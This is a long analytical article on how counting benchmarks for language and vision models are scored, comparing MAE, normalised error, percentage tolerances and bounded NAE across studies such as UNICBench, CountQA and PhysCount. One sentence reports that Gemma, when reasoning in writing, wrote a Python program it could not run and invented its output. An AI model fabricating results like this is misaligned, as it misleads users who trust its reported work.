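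Some expected counts have no simple formula. In a second task, the model has to count how often the most frequent symbol occurs. With 50 tokens and two symbols, that count averages 27.8, not 25, because one symbol nearly always occurs more often than the other by chance. Yehudai and colleagues estimate the expected count by simulating 1,000 sequences.

### n/m or n/m + 1

The paper gives two denominators for the task with a queried symbol. The main text gives the expected count as n/m, while the appendix says the evaluation divides by n/m + 1. The appendix is right for this test, because n/m leaves out the occurrence the design guarantees. The difference is small when symbols are common, but with 50 tokens and 512 symbols, n/m is about 0.10 and n/m + 1 is about 1.10, so the same error scores about 11 times as high under the main text's formula.

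To see what this does to a program that guesses the average, let X be the number of occurrences beyond the guaranteed one. X has an average of λ = n/m and roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The true count is 1 + X and the guess is 1 + λ, so the error is |X − λ|. Ruzankin (2020), in *On absolute central moments of Poisson distribution*, gives its average, a result that two statisticians found independently in 1958:

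average of |X − λ| = 2 × e^(−λ) × λ^(k + 1) / k!

where k is λ rounded down to a whole number. With 50 tokens and 512 symbols, λ is 0.098 and k is 0, so the average error is 2 × 0.907 × 0.098, or about 0.18. The table applies the formula to sequences of 50 tokens.

| Symbols (m) | Expected count (n/m + 1) | MAE of guessing the average | MAE divided by n/m + 1 | MAE divided by n/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
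| 16 | 4.13 | 1.40 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 2.56 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 128 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 1.35 |
| 256 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 1.65 |
| 512 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.81 |

Both columns score the same answers from the same guessing program. When the error is divided by n/m, guessing seems to get steadily worse as symbols are added, but when it is divided by n/m + 1, the score first rises a little and then falls to less than half its starting value.

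These figures assume that all symbols are equally likely, that the program is given n and m, and that it may answer with a fraction such as 1.10. They also count the guaranteed occurrence in addition to 50 random draws. If it replaces one of the 50, the expected count with 16 symbols is 4.06, not 4.13. The Poisson formula is an approximation. *The mean absolute deviation of the classical discrete distributions* (Elezović, 2026) also gives the exact formula for a fixed number of draws, which changes the first score under n/m + 1 from 0.34 to 0.33 and has almost no effect on the last.

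Even with the right denominator, the score for guessing varies between conditions. A model whose normalised error falls from 0.40 with 64 symbols to 0.16 with 512 may have learned only that most answers are 1. Dividing each model's MAE by the MAE of the guess would solve this, because guessing would then score 1 in every condition. The scaled errors used in forecasting are based on the same idea.

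Yehudai and colleagues draw a dashed line in their charts to show how well guessing does. If that line stands for guessing the true average, and the denominator is n/m + 1, it should run from 0.34 at 16 symbols to 0.16 at 512, with a low hump in between. A line that climbs to about 1.8 would fit the n/m denominator. If it climbs to only about 0.9, that would be explained by a program that guesses n/m and leaves out the guaranteed occurrence. Under n/m + 1, that guess scores 0.38 with 16 symbols and 0.91 with 512.

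### Small transformers trained from scratch

In the 2024 version, Yehudai and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with embedding sizes between 8 and 128. For each size, they found the number of symbols at which exact-match accuracy fell below 80%. That number rose roughly in proportion to the embedding size, as the theory predicts.

For the current version, Yehudai and colleagues trained new models on about 1.5 million sequences each and scored them with the normalised error. The models counted a queried symbol almost perfectly when there were few distinct symbols, but performance dropped sharply around the point where the number of symbols passed the embedding size. They did far worse at finding the count of the most frequent symbol. The models for this task had three layers and embedding sizes of 16, 32 or 64, and the sequences were 50 tokens long. Even with 16 symbols, they barely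 did better than guessing. An embedding size of 16 or more should be enough for 16 symbols, so a shortage of dimensions does not explain this failure. Yehudai and colleagues point out that the model has to keep a separate count for every symbol and then compare them all.

Another experiment tested the models on symbols missing from their training data. Standard transformers failed completely, because the embedding of a new symbol is untrained noise. The models could handle new symbols when symbols were represented as points on a number line or as fixed random vectors. As evidence, Yehudai and colleagues note that the absolute error stayed flat as m grew.

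When sequence length is fixed, an absolute error that stays flat as the number of symbols grows is weaker evidence than it appears. Whether it is a good result depends on how low the error is, because guessing the average also becomes more accurate. Guessing gives an MAE of 1.40 with 16 symbols and 0.18 with 512, so an MAE of 0.3 would be excellent with 16 symbols but worse than guessing with 512.

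### Four pretrained language models

Yehudai and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Phi 3.5 Mini, which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters. The sequences had 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 tokens, drawn from 2, 4 or 8 symbols. The prompt asked for a single number, so the models could not write out a step-by-step count. Each combination of length and number of symbols had ten random sequences, so each model answered 180 questions.

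With only ten sequences, a single miscount affects the average score more when the expected count is small. Being off by one in one sequence raises the average by about 0.06 with 5 tokens and 8 symbols, where the expected count is 1.6, and by about 0.006 with 30 tokens and 2 symbols, where the expected count is 16.

Yehudai and colleagues report that the pretrained models fail in ways similar to the small transformers. When they let Gemma reason in writing, its normalised error still grew considerably with the length of the sequence. Sometimes it lost its place and counted a token that was not there, for example answering 7 when the count was 6. At other times it wrote a short Python program that it could not run and invented the output.

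The denominator cannot cause that growth. With two symbols, guessing the average count gives an error of 0.21 on sequences of 10 tokens and 0.14 on sequences of 30, by the exact formula. The Poisson approximation is poor here because each token has a one-in-two chance of matching. Since the error from guessing falls with length, a model's error that rises with length is good evidence that longer sequences are harder for it.

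All four models date from 2024 and were small even then, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026. Dai and Fan tested far more models, though on identical items and with exact matching. They found that the typical limit rose only 1.6-fold across release years, while the amount of text the models could take in grew about 80-fold.

### Where a model's error meets the guessing line

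In 2024, Yehudai and colleagues reported a threshold for small transformers based on exact-match accuracy. With the normalised error, a comparable threshold would be the number of symbols at which a model's error reaches the guessing line. Dividing by n/m + 1 instead of n/m does not change this threshold if both curves use the same denominator, because equal errors stay equal when divided by the same number.

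The threshold depends on the choice of guess. Take a hypothetical model with an MAE of 0.3 for any number of symbols, again on sequences of 50 tokens. Its MAE equals that of guessing the average at about 280 symbols. A program that always answers 1 has an MAE of n/m, which equals the model's at 167 symbols. If the program guesses n/m, its MAE never falls below 1, so the two never meet and the model seems to have no threshold.

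Always answering 1 is the best of these guesses when there are more than about 72 symbols, because more than half the true counts are then 1. With 512 symbols, its normalised error is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for guessing the average. A test of whether a model is counting should compare it with the best available guess, which for absolute error is the median of the possible counts rather than their average.

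Mixing the denominators would be a more serious mistake. If the model's error were divided by n/m + 1 and the guessing line by n/m, the hypothetical model would score 0.27 with 512 symbols, and guessing the average would score 1.81. The model would look nearly seven times better than guessing, although guessing is actually more accurate.

Exact-match accuracy needs no denominator, but it has the same problem. On sequences of 50 tokens, a program that always answers 1 is right 4% of the time with 16 symbols, 46% with 64 and 91% with 512. With more than about 224 symbols, the program would pass the 80% accuracy rule from the 2024 version. That rule worked in 2024 because the average count stayed close to 11, and no single answer is right very often when counts are that large.

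## Mixed documents and everyday photographs: accepting answers within a percentage

Tests can also use normalised absolute error to decide whether an answer passes. Under a relative tolerance of 10%, an answer is correct if it lies within 10% of the target count, and the score is the share of correct answers. Two recent tests score models this way. UNICBench uses documents, images and sound recordings with counts from 0 to 71,176, while CountQA uses everyday photographs, most of which show 20 objects or fewer.

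### The measures in UNICBench

*UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests a total of 45 models with 5,508 questions about images, 5,888 about documents and 2,905 about audio clips. The documents include web pages, program code, data tables, musical scores and classical Chinese prose. One question is how many notes a piece by Bach contains (the answer is 272). Another is how many mishaps Marlow, the narrator of *Heart of Darkness*, recounts before he reaches the big river (5).

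Rong and colleagues report MAE and three other measures:

- The success rate is the share of questions for which they could read a number in the model's reply.
- Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of (ŷ − y)², which gives large misses much more weight.
- The hit rate is the share of answers that fall within a tolerance τ.

An answer is a hit if

|ŷ − y| / max(1, y) ≤ τ

For targets of 1 or more, the left side is the NAE of that answer. Rong and colleagues set τ to 0 (exact match), 10% and 20%.

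In *UNICBench*'s examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 275 to the Bach question and 6 to the Marlow question. The NAEs are 0.01 and 0.2 respectively, so only the Bach answer passes with a 10% tolerance, and both pass with 20%.

### Where a tolerance turns into exact match

Counts are whole numbers, so the largest miss that passes is τ × y, rounded down. A miss by one therefore passes only if the target is at least 1/τ, which is 20 for a 5% tolerance, 10 for 10% and 5 for 20%. For smaller targets, only an exact answer passes.

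| Target | Accepted at 5% | Accepted at 10% | Accepted at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 to 6 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 to 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 to 11 | 8 to 12 |
| 19 | 19 | 18 to 20 | 16 to 22 |
| 20 | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 | 16 to 24 |
| 100 | 95 to 105 | 90 to 110 | 80 to 120 |

If answers within 10% of the target are accepted, a model that always answers one too many scores 0% on targets of 9 and 100% on targets of 10, although its NAE hardly changes (0.11 and 0.10).

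The effect of a tolerance therefore depends on the size of the targets. The median target in the text part of UNICBench is 4, so for at least half of those questions even the 20% tolerance accepts only the exact answer. The effect is clearest in the audio part, where short clips of everyday sounds contain 1.56 events on average and OpenAI's GPT-Audio has a hit rate of 33.9% at all three tolerances. Rong and colleagues explain that with counts this small, any wrong number is more than 20% off.

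Small counts don't explain every case. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B also answered questions about long meeting recordings, where targets can reach the hundreds, and its hit rate is still 7.9% at all three tolerances. On medium-difficulty audio questions, which have targets from 11 to 100, its MAE was 70.9, so its answers were usually too far off to fall within even a 20% tolerance.

### A few large counts decide the MAE

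In the text part of UNICBench, the average count is 3.5 for web pages, 12 for program code, 59 for JSON data files, 109 for musical scores and 291 for data tables. The overall average of 120 implies that the remaining seven sources together average about 305. These include files in LaTeX, a typesetting system for scientific papers, and one LaTeX file has the highest target in the test, 71,176.

Answering 0 to that one LaTeX question would add about 12 to a model's MAE, while answering 0 to all 1,176 questions about web pages would add only about 0.7.

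The 22 models in the text part therefore rank very differently by MAE and by hit rate. The table shows seven of these models. Both measures cover only the answers that Rong and colleagues could read.

| Model | Readable answers | Exact | Within 10% | Rank by 10% hit rate | MAE | Rank by MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2% | 63.3% | 72.8% | 1 | 30.5 | 3 |
| o3 | 96.8% | 61.1% | 68.2% | 2 | 112.9 | 19 |
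| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.7% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 3 | 34.6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 5 | 23.4 | 2 |
| Phi-4 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 42.6% | 10 | 9.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.6% | 35.3% | 40.6% | 13 | 1,665.2 | 22 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 20 | 76.2 | 13 |

OpenAI's o3 ranks second at every tolerance but 19th by MAE. Llama 4 Scout gets within 10% half as often as o3 but has a lower MAE. o3 has a smaller average error than Scout on targets up to 10 (3.5 compared with 4.5) and from 11 to 100 (16.4 compared with 17.4), but a larger one on targets above 100 (1,511 compared with 932). Judging from how the MAEs for each range combine into the total, targets above 100 make up about 7% of the questions, but they account for about 94% of o3's MAE. A program that always answered 0 would have an MAE of 120, only slightly higher than o3's.

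GPT-5-mini has the worst MAE because of a single answer. As with the spreads in the Padova study, dividing the average squared error by the average error gives a lower limit for the largest error, here 1.4 × 10¹⁰ / 1,665, or about 8.4 million. GPT-5-mini's errors add up to about 9.6 million, so one answer accounts for most of the total. The model's MAE is 2,348 for targets of 10 or less and 18 for targets from 11 to 100, so the question had a target of 10 or less. Without this answer, GPT-5-mini's MAE would be roughly 100.

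Rong and colleagues describe a milder case, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 has an MAE of 46.9 with reasoning on and 75.3 with it off. They found that the two versions perform similarly on most questions, and that a few very high counts cause most of the gap.

Hit rate and MAE also conflict in some of the image results. Of 21 models, InternVL3.5-241B has the highest hit rate at every tolerance but ranks tenth by MAE. In *Give the Model a Finger*, letting Qwen3-VL-32B tag the objects it counted raised its exact-match accuracy by 3.5 points but nearly quadrupled its MAE, to 23.3.

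To limit cost and waiting time, Rong and colleagues ran GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and o3 with low reasoning, so the UNICBench scores do not measure what these models can do at their best.

### What happens when a model often fails to answer

Microsoft's Phi-4 has the lowest MAE in the text part, 9.6, but Rong and colleagues could read only 69.7% of its answers. They leave unreadable answers out of every measure except the success rate, so a model can improve its MAE by giving unreadable answers to the questions with the largest counts. On targets above 100, Phi-4's average error is 551, worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 337. Its overall MAE can be as low as 9.6 only if at most 1.5% of its readable answers were to questions with targets above 100.

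Leaving out unreadable answers also raises hit rates. Qwen3-8B is fifth by exact match, with 53.3% of its readable answers correct. If unreadable answers counted as wrong, it would score 36.7% and fall to tenth.

In the audio part, GPT-Audio has an MAE of 0.9 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-Instruct has an MAE of 29.6. But GPT-Audio gave readable answers to only 64.0% of the questions, the same percentage as were about short clips. It has no results for the harder questions about meetings, some of which came with files too large for the service that ran the model. On the one type of question where both models have results, their errors are nearly the same, at 0.9 and 1.0. Rong and colleagues point out that refusing difficult items lowers a model's MAE, so the MAE should be read together with the success rate.

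### CountQA: how much a tolerance helps

Photographs of ordinary scenes have a narrower range of counts. For *CountQA*, Tamarapalli, Grover and colleagues (2025) took 1,001 photographs of things such as fruit in bowls, tools and parked cars. They counted the objects on the spot, where they could look from several angles and find partly hidden items. The 1,528 questions have a mean target of 12.1, a median of 9 and a maximum of 400. *CountQA* reports the exact-match accuracy of 15 models and the shares of their answers within 5% and 10% of the target.

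Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three measures. It was exactly right on 42.9% of questions, within 5% on 46.0% and within 10% on 58.3%. Moving from exact match to a 5% tolerance adds only 3 points, while moving from 5% to 10% adds 12. This is as expected, because about 85% of the questions have targets of 20 or less. With a 5% tolerance, only exact answers are accepted for targets below 20, whereas with a 10% tolerance, answers that are off by one are accepted once the target reaches 10.

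The results by range show where the tolerance helps. The percentages imply the number of questions in each range.

| Objects | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, exact | Gemini, within 5% | Gemini, within 10% | Claude 4 Sonnet, exact | Claude, within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 287 | 60.3% | 60.3% | 63.1% | 44.9% | 46.7% |
| 6 to 10 | 568 | 44.0% | 45.8% | 52.5% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| 11 to 20 | 445 | 39.3% | 40.5% | 64.0% | 22.4% | 45.8% |
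| 21 to 50 | 192 | 27.6% | 40.3% | 53.9% | 24.5% | 44.3% |
| 51 or more | 36 | 13.9% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 5.6% | 50.0% |

For Gemini, the 10% tolerance adds about 3 points in the lowest range, 25 points for 11 to 20 objects and 53 points in the highest range. Nearly half of the additional answers counted as correct are in the range of 11 to 20 objects, where an answer can be off by one, or by two when the true count is 20. The figures for the highest range are imprecise because it has 36 questions, so a single answer changes the result by 2.8 points.

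Gemini's exact-match accuracy falls steadily as the number of objects grows, but its accuracy within 10% does not. Tamarapalli and colleagues take the widening gap as a sign that models lose precision while keeping an approximate sense of quantity. That is probably right, but the 10% rule, like Dai and Fan's 5% rule, also accepts more answers as the count grows. Three answers pass for 12 objects, and 21 pass for 100. Similar accuracy within 10% at both counts therefore doesn't mean that the model counts both equally well.

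A few of the gains at low counts can't come from the stated rule. With 1 to 5 objects, no wrong whole number is within 10% of the target, yet Gemini has eight more correct answers in the 10% column than in the exact column. With 6 to 10 objects, the 5% tolerance should also change nothing, but it adds ten correct answers. Tamarapalli and colleagues do not explain these gains, so small differences between the columns at low counts are not good evidence of near misses.

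The ranking changes little whether answers must match exactly or only fall within 10% of the correct count. Gemini 2.5 Flash is fourth under the exact rule and second under the looser one, but it and the models closest to it score within a few points of one another on both measures, with margins of error of about 2.5 points.

Rerunning the test may give slightly different scores because of how the software treats unreadable replies. EvalScope's documentation page for *CountQA* describes a public version that reports exact match and accuracy within the 5% tolerance. This version scores a reply without digits as 0, whereas UNICBench would leave it out.

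Scores on CountQA have risen since 2025. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *CountQA* gives 77.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus. The page does not state which rule it used, but 77.0% is higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's result under any of the three rules. Small models still score much lower. Wizwand's *Visual Counting on CountQA* has scores from April 2026 for ten models, and the highest is 37.6%, for Vero Q3T-8B.

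Newer tests of counting in images often allow no tolerance. *HoloCount* (2026), with 2,480 questions, reports exact-match accuracy. Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark* also requires the exact number, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% on it and Gemini 4 Neon 92.3%. The sample questions Roboflow publishes have answers between 4 and 22. A 10% tolerance would make no difference for counts below 10, because an error of one is already more than 10%.

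### Hit rate and mean NAE

For targets of at least 1, a simple inequality links the hit rate to the mean NAE:

share of answers outside the tolerance ≤ mean NAE / τ

Each answer outside the tolerance adds more than τ to the sum of the errors, so few answers can be outside it if the average is low. If the mean NAE is 0.05, for example, at least half the answers are within 10% of the true count.

A model with a hit rate of 99% can still have an enormous mean NAE. The answer that inflated GPT-5-mini's MAE is one of about 5,750 readable answers, so it lowers the hit rate by less than 0.02 percentage points, but it would add at least 140 to the mean NAE.

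Hit rates are protected against extreme answers, but they discard the size of each miss. With a target of 100 and a 10% tolerance, the answers 111 and 9 million both fail, and 100 and 110 both pass. Reporting several tolerances recovers some of this detail. On the images in UNICBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro was exactly right 20.3% of the time, within 10% but not exact another 17.2%, and between 10% and 20% off another 13.8%. The other 48.7% of its answers were more than 20% off, and the hit rates don't show by how much.

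Small targets can't dominate a hit rate as they can the mean NAE, but they are allowed less absolute error. An answer of 8 fails when the correct count is 9, although it is off by only one, while an answer of 90 passes when the correct count is 100.

Low answers still have an advantage under a percentage tolerance when a model is uncertain. With a 10% tolerance, answering 9 when there are 10 objects passes, but answering 10 when there are 9 fails, because the same miss is a larger share of the smaller target. If a model's probability is split between 9 and 10, it should therefore answer 9, which passes either way. If the probability is split among 90, 100 and 110, answering 99 passes in all three cases, even though the model assigns no probability to 99.

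## Mirrors and glass: forty models ranked by two measures

Bounded NAE scores ordinary misses by their size but caps the error at 1, so the largest misses all score the same. A percentage tolerance treats every answer outside it as equally wrong. *PhysCount*, a test of counting in photographs with mirrors and glass, uses bounded NAE alongside MAE to score 40 multimodal models and five people. The top-ranked model differs between the two measures, and so does the kind of question that appears harder.

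### Four kinds of question about one die

In one of the photographs, a single die is visible seven times, once directly and six times in mirrors. The right count depends on the question:

| Kind of question | What it asks for | Right answers for the die |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Every place where the object is visible | 7 |
| Entity | The physical objects (two questions) | 1, 1 |
| Image formation | Appearances of one type, here reflections | 6 |
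| Correspondence | Dice with more than one reflection; dice with none; the most reflections of any one die | 1, 0, 6 |

All the questions about one kind of object in one image form a group. The test has 546 images, 651 groups and 4,595 questions, about seven per group. The answers range from 0 to 196. One annotator marked the appearances, recorded which ones belonged to the same object and wrote the questions. A second annotator checked the markings, GPT-5.6 Sol used them to recalculate the answers, and a third annotator settled the disagreements.

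Each model ran with its strongest reasoning setting and answered every question separately with a single whole number. Five people answered all 4,595 questions from the same images.

### What the bounds do

The formula changes NAE in two places:

bounded NAE = min(1, |ŷ − y| / max(y, 1))

The "max" deals with targets of 0, as in UNICBench, and the "min" caps the result at 1.

| Target | Answers that score between 0 and 1 | Answers that score 1 |
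|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 or more |
| 1 | None | 0, and 2 or more |
| 2 | 1 and 3 (both 0.5) | 0, and 4 or more |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 0, and 6 or more |
| 10 | 1 to 9 and 11 to 19 | 0, and 20 or more |

At targets of 0 and 1, bounded NAE is equivalent to exact match. At any target above 0, an answer of at least twice the true count scores the same as an answer of 0, as it does under the capped reward in *LARFT*. A model that counts each object and its reflection as two objects therefore gets the worst possible score.

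The cap also weakens the advantage of low answers. Suppose a model can't tell whether a picture shows a lower count a or a higher count b, with b at least twice a, and assigns probability p to the lower one. If it answers b and the truth is a, the cost is 1. If it answers a and the truth is b, the cost is (b − a) / b. The lower answer is therefore the better choice when

p > (b − a) / (2b − a)

When the choice is between one die and seven, that threshold is 46%. Without the cap it would be 12.5%, so a model could do best by answering 1 even if it thought 7 was far more likely. The cap has no effect when the choice is between 1 and 2.

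Other tests turn much the same ratio into a score, where 1 is perfect. *UHR-Micro* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to counts of tiny objects in satellite and aerial images. *EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a test of the visual skills a robot would need, gives partial credit this way when a question does not require a precise count, and uses exact match when it does. At a target of 1, the two rules give the same score.

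A different denominator can separate small errors from large ones where bounded NAE scores them the same. *VLM2-Bench* (2025), which tests whether models can match visual cues across several images, divides the counting error by the larger of y − 1 and the number of images minus y, where y is the true count. This is the largest possible error if the answer has to lie between 1 and the number of images. With four images and a true count of 1, answering 2 gives a normalised error of 0.33 and answering 4 gives 1, whereas bounded NAE gives 1 for both. The same method would suit the entity questions about mirrors, since a picture can't show more objects than appearances. For the die, answering 2 would then give an error of 1/6 and answering 7 would give an error of 1.

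### Two measures, two winners

*PhysCount* gives bounded NAE as a percentage. It averages the scores first over questions of the same kind within each group and then over the groups, so a group with four correspondence questions has no more weight than a group with one. The table shows results on appearance questions for eleven of the 40 models, in order of MAE.

| Model | MAE | Bounded NAE |
|---|---|---|
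| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.724 | 20.08% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 2 8B | 3.690 | 28.70% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision 15B | 3.779 | 30.31% |
| Ovis2.6-80B | 4.132 | 31.39% |
| Granite Vision 4.1 4B | 4.152 | 34.73% |
| Molmo2-8B | 4.174 | 29.30% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.192 | 17.96% |
| Molmo2-4B | 4.284 | 27.98% |
| ERNIE 4.5 VL 28B | 4.682 | 32.62% |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | 5.582 | 44.59% |
| Ovis2.6-30B | 8.207 | 58.71% |

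Gemini 3.7 Flash has the lowest MAE of all 40 models, and Qwen3.5-122B has the lowest bounded NAE. Qwen's MAE is over 50% higher than Gemini's and slightly worse than that of Granite Vision, a model with 4 billion parameters. But Granite's bounded NAE is nearly twice Qwen's.

The likely reason is that Qwen does well on most scenes and badly on a few crowded ones. Its MAE is about 1.47 objects higher than Gemini's. If each group has one appearance question, as in all six groups that *PhysCount* prints in full, that difference comes to roughly 960 objects over the test. With targets as high as 196, ten or so very bad answers could account for all of it. Under bounded NAE, one group can add at most 1/651, or 0.15 percentage points, to the average, so ten such answers would add no more than 1.5 points. Unreadable answers may also contribute to some of the reversals, because they receive the maximum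 NAE but do not count towards the MAE.

Across all 40 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. With a correlation of that size, the two measures typically rank a little under a fifth of all pairs of models in opposite orders. They therefore separate good models from poor ones in much the same way, but often differ on the order of two models of similar ability. They also rank Gemma 4-E4B and Ovis2.6-30B, two of the weakest models, in opposite orders.

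According to the written discussion of these results, Qwen3.5-397B has the lowest appearance error, but in the results table two other models have the lowest errors, one on each measure.

### Three misses by one

To illustrate how models go wrong, *PhysCount* prints the reasoning behind three wrong answers, each of which is off by exactly one:

- Two potted plants stand on a shelf and three are visible in a mirror. Asked for the total number of appearances, MiniCPM-V 4.6 assumed that the mirror showed one copy of each plant on the shelf and answered 4 instead of 5.
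- Two shoes lie against a mirror, so four are visible. Asked how many different shoes there are, Gemma 4-31B answered 3 instead of 2.
- A dancer is on stage in front of mirrors. Asked how many people appear on the stage with no reflection, Qwen3.8-27B answered 1 instead of 0.

The absolute error is 1 each time, but bounded NAE is 0.2 for the plants (an appearance question), 0.5 for the shoes (an entity question) and 1 for the dancer (a correspondence question). The scores rise in the test's order of difficulty entirely because the target counts differ.

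*PhysCount* concludes that models count visible appearances more easily than they answer entity and correspondence questions. Bounded NAE supports this for Gemini and all the weaker models in the table below, but MAE reverses the order.

| | MAE, appearance | MAE, correspondence | Bounded NAE, appearance | Bounded NAE, correspondence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.59% | 2.21% |
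| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.724 | 1.396 | 20.08% | 33.88% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 2 8B | 3.690 | 2.749 | 28.70% | 67.94% |
| Molmo2-4B | 4.284 | 2.200 | 27.98% | 63.45% |
| Ovis2.6-30B | 8.207 | 2.404 | 58.71% | 63.92% |

The results for people show the effect of target size most clearly. People's answers are off by almost the same amount on both kinds of question, yet their bounded NAE is nearly four times as high on correspondence questions. Dividing bounded NAE by MAE gives the average penalty for being off by one object. For people, this penalty is 0.18 on appearance questions and 0.60 on correspondence questions, which is 3.3 times as high.

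The targets in the six groups that the test prints in full would produce about this ratio. The appearance questions in these groups have targets of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 7. Of the 19 correspondence questions, seven have a target of 0 and seven have a target of 1. A miss by one would give an average normalised error of 0.27 on the appearance questions and 0.84 on the correspondence questions, which is 3.1 times as much. Smaller targets can therefore explain nearly all of the difference in people's scores.

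For Gemini, too, each object of error adds 3.3 times as much to the NAE on correspondence questions, but its MAE on them is only about half as large. Its bounded NAE is therefore 1.7 times as high.

Bounded NAE makes questions with small targets look hard, while MAE makes them look easy, so the lower MAE doesn't mean that correspondence questions are easier either. A model can be off by 100 when a picture shows 196 objects, but when the answer is 1, its error can be large only if it answers far too high.

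Exact-match accuracy for each kind of question would be a better guide, but *PhysCount* reports it only for whole groups. The mean bounded NAE does give a lower limit on the share of wrong answers, because a wrong answer scores at most 1. With each group given equal weight, Gemini is wrong on at least 34% of correspondence questions and at least 20% of appearance questions. The true share for correspondence questions is probably not much higher, because most wrong answers at small targets score the full 1. For appearance questions it could be far higher. If every wrong answer scored 0.27, as a miss by one does in the six printed groups, Gemini would be wrong 73% of the time. Gemini could therefore be giving the exact answer more often on correspondence questions than on appearance questions.

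Guessing also works better for some kinds of question than for others. On the six printed groups, a program that always answers 1 would have a bounded NAE of 73% on appearance questions, 50% on correspondence questions and 17% on entity questions, where eight of the eleven answers are 1. The test's researchers chose these groups as illustrations, so the full test may give different figures. Still, the better models typically have an entity NAE of around 30%, which is hard to judge without knowing the program's NAE on the full test.

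### A relative score that rises while accuracy falls

Relative scores and exact answers conflict in the same way on crowded scenes without mirrors. Mundra, Mondal and colleagues (2026), in *What do MLLMs know about "Waldo"?*, asked models 400 counting questions about scenes full of similar objects, such as how many pillows have vertical stripes. They scored each answer by mean relative accuracy, which is the share of ten tolerances the answer meets, ranging from an error below 5% to an error below 50%.

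Averaged over the models, exact-match accuracy fell from 35.4% when the target was 3 to 28.9% when it was 5, while mean relative accuracy rose from 0.50 to 0.52. A miss by one is a 33% error at a target of 3, which passes four of the ten tolerances, and a 20% error at a target of 5, which passes six. Mean relative accuracy therefore makes five objects look slightly easier to count than three, although the models were right less often. At targets of 1 and 2, every wrong answer fails all ten tolerances, so mean relative accuracy is the same as exact-match accuracy.

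At higher targets, the errors grew faster than the targets they were divided by, so the normalised error rose. The models undercounted by an average of 2.3 objects at a target of 7 (a third of the target) and by 9.6 at a target of 14 (68%). No answer at 14 was exact.

Mundra and colleagues also compared counts for a whole scene with the smaller counts for its parts. On real photographs, people had a mean relative accuracy of 90.1% for whole scenes and 86.4% for parts, while InternVL3-8B scored 5.7% for whole scenes and 36.7% for parts. The smaller counts may well have lowered both scores for parts, but having less to search raised the model's score by much more.

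### Comparisons that keep the targets fixed

The strictest score in *PhysCount* is the share of groups in which every answer is exactly right. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 13.36% (87 of 651 groups) and was the only model above 10%. People averaged 95.98%. This score does not normalise errors, so normalisation cannot explain the gap between people and models.

But group accuracy does not show which kind of question causes the failures. With about seven questions in each group, a model that answered 75% of questions of every kind correctly, with independent errors, would answer about 13% of groups perfectly. We would therefore expect Gemini's result even if all four kinds were equally hard. The same calculation for people gives an accuracy of about 99.4% per question.

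Two experiments with Qwen3.8-27B are more informative because the model answered the same questions under different conditions. The targets did not change, so any change in bounded NAE came from the model's answers. In the first experiment, the researchers limited the longer side of each image to 512 pixels and compared the results with those at a limit of 4,096 pixels. In the second, they kept the larger images and put all the questions in a group into one prompt.

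| Measure | 512 pixels, separate questions | 4,096 pixels, separate questions | 4,096 pixels, questions together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance NAE | 28.36% | 19.89% | 19.37% |
| Entity NAE | 37.95% | 32.42% | 26.26% |
| Image-formation NAE | 37.08% | 29.66% | 32.76% |
| Correspondence NAE | 49.31% | 44.68% | 33.39% |
| Groups answered perfectly | 5.38% | 7.37% | 23.96% |

More detail in the images cut the appearance error by 30% but the correspondence error by only 9%. Asking the questions together cut the appearance error by only 3% and the correspondence error by 25%. If the two kinds of question differed only in the size of their targets, each change should cut both errors by a similar proportion. The results suggest that many correspondence errors have a separate cause, which sharper images do little to fix.

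The number of perfect groups rose from 48 to 156 when the model received the questions together. This result doesn't depend on any divisor either. The other questions may have helped the model work out which appearances belonged to the same object, or simply understand what each question was asking. In the dancer example, Qwen3.8-27B correctly described one real person and two reflections, but then interpreted the question as asking for the number of real dancers and ignored the condition about having no reflection. A separate question asking for the number of real people could have prevented that mistake.

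Ni and colleagues make a similar comparison in *UHR-Micro*. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 23.4% when it counted objects in a whole aerial or satellite image and 12.9% when it counted those in a marked region. Regions usually hold fewer objects, so the lower score might be due to a smaller divisor, which makes each miscount count for more. But when the researchers cropped the image to the region, the score rose to 36.7% even though the right answers were the same, so much of the difficulty was in finding the objects in a very large image.

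*PhysCount* also reports that correspondence NAE was higher for 31 of the 40 models when an object's appearances were of different types, such as one direct view and one reflection, than when they were all of one type. This finding is harder to separate from target size, because the researchers adjusted the comparison for how many times an object appeared but not for the size of the right answers. If one set of questions has more answers of 0 and 1, part of the difference could come from the divisor.

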